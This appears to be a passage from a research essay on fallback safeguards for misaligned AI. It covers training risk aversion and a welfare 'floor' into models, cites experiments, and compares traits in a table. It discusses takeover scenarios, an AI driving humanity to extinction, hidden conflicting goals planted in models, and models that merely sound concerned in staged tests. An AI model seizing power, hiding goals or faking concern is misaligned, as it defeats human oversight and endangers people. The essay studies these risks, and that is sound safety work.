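Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to instil than obedience. Developers can calculate the right answer to any gamble, so they never reward the wrong choice by mistake. The target is also broad, since an AI could want almost anything and still be risk-averse. And models seem to learn it quickly. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4o chose cautiously and described itself as cautious after a single pass through 32 examples.

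It is much less certain whether caution about small sums carries over to the chance to rule the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests this. In the version listed by the machine learning conference ICML, a small model trained on low stakes remained at least partly risk-averse when the stakes were 98 orders of magnitude higher. The choices were hypothetical, and the model had no chance of taking power.

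Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil risk aversion using constitutions, which were short first-person descriptions of a character with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave one copy of a model a constitution in its instructions, then trained a second copy to respond the same way without it. The training prompts were open-ended decisions about matters such as personal finance and charity, with none of the numerical menus used in the tests.

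When the form of the questions changed, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the original menus. On two Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better. Statements about what kind of agent the model was worked better than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually didn't help. This suggests that developers trying to instil a floor might do better to describe someone who can't bear cruelty than to list prohibited conditions. The trait would spread to new situations, but developers would lose control over exactly where the floor lies.

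The training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The tests were questionnaires, so this may mean little for an AI that is planning how to use a galaxy. But a floor takes few resources only if the AI is patient. A side effect like this could make an AI that cares slightly about people unwilling to wait while it builds them shelters.

### Why caution doesn't replace a floor

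Risk aversion is meant to prevent a takeover, whereas a floor limits the damage after one. If a risk-averse AI took over anyway, its risk aversion could make things worse. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a hellish future. They advise companies not to combine risk aversion with valuing only human welfare. A floor without a survival guarantee carries the same danger of extinction.

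Finnveden lists diminishing returns to resources among the traits that might make a misaligned AI easier to deal with, whereas Gloor wanted to steer away from AIs with this trait. Such an AI gets almost nothing from additional resources, so, like the one that only protects a single paperclip, it could use a galaxy's resources for harmful research and lose almost nothing it values. Both Finnveden and Gloor can be right, because the trait makes a peaceful bargain more likely but removes one limit on harmful research if the bargain fails.

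### Which trait would last

A capable AI would probably examine its own values and might revise those that seemed arbitrary. Thornley and MacAskill argue that their version of risk aversion would survive this. It satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so nobody can drain the AI's resources through a series of trades that it accepts one at a time. Repeating a gamble many times also doesn't make it attractive to the AI, as it would under some other kinds of risk aversion.

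The argument about trades also covers a floor that has a fixed weight in the AI's goals, however small. An AI that wants paperclips and gives a billionth of its concern to preventing agony is consistent. An AI that would accept no risk to the floor, however small the risk or large the gain, would violate the continuity axiom, though that alone may not be enough to make it give up the floor. Consistency also doesn't show that training would produce a stable preference. A model may have learned only to sound concerned in the situations that developers staged.

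| Trait | Can developers reward it accurately? | What might undo it on reflection? | Has anyone tested it as a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival guarantee | Yes, by counting people in staged situations | A narrower idea of who counts as a living human | No known experiment |
| Non-interference | Only after choosing a baseline and a boundary | A successor that the rule doesn't cover | No known experiment |
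| Absence of spite | Fairly well, in games where harming a rival lowers the AI's own score | A decision that being vengeful helps in bargaining | No known experiment |
| Ban on severe suffering | In clear cases, but not for unfamiliar minds | A convenient theory of which minds can suffer | No known experiment |
| Risk aversion | Yes, with a formula | Few obvious pressures | Only through hypothetical gambles |

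Of the four traits that concern how an AI treats people, an absence of spite looks easiest to instil and keep. It requires no definition of a good life, and an AI without spite has little reason to become spiteful. But such an AI can still neglect people or experiment on them.

A survival guarantee is the easiest to check, but it may not be the easiest to learn, because human writing rarely separates concern for survival from concern for how people live. This favors a simple ban on agony, which an AI could learn from the same writing. Non-interference looks hardest to learn, because the AI would have to infer a particular baseline and boundary from examples that also fit many other baselines and boundaries.

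Researchers could begin to study a floor with tests like those used for risk aversion. They could train a model on situations where it runs a clinic or a small settlement, then test it with whole populations, with unfamiliar kinds of minds, and in simulations where nobody can correct it. They could also give the model a hidden conflicting goal before this training, as in the Plan B experiments, and see whether the floor still affects its behaviour when the cue appears. In a reply in *Risk averse AIs*, the proposal's author was unsure that training could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse, and thought the odds somewhat better for the less capable AIs that precede it. A floor would probably face the same limit, and its developers would have no formula for the right answer.
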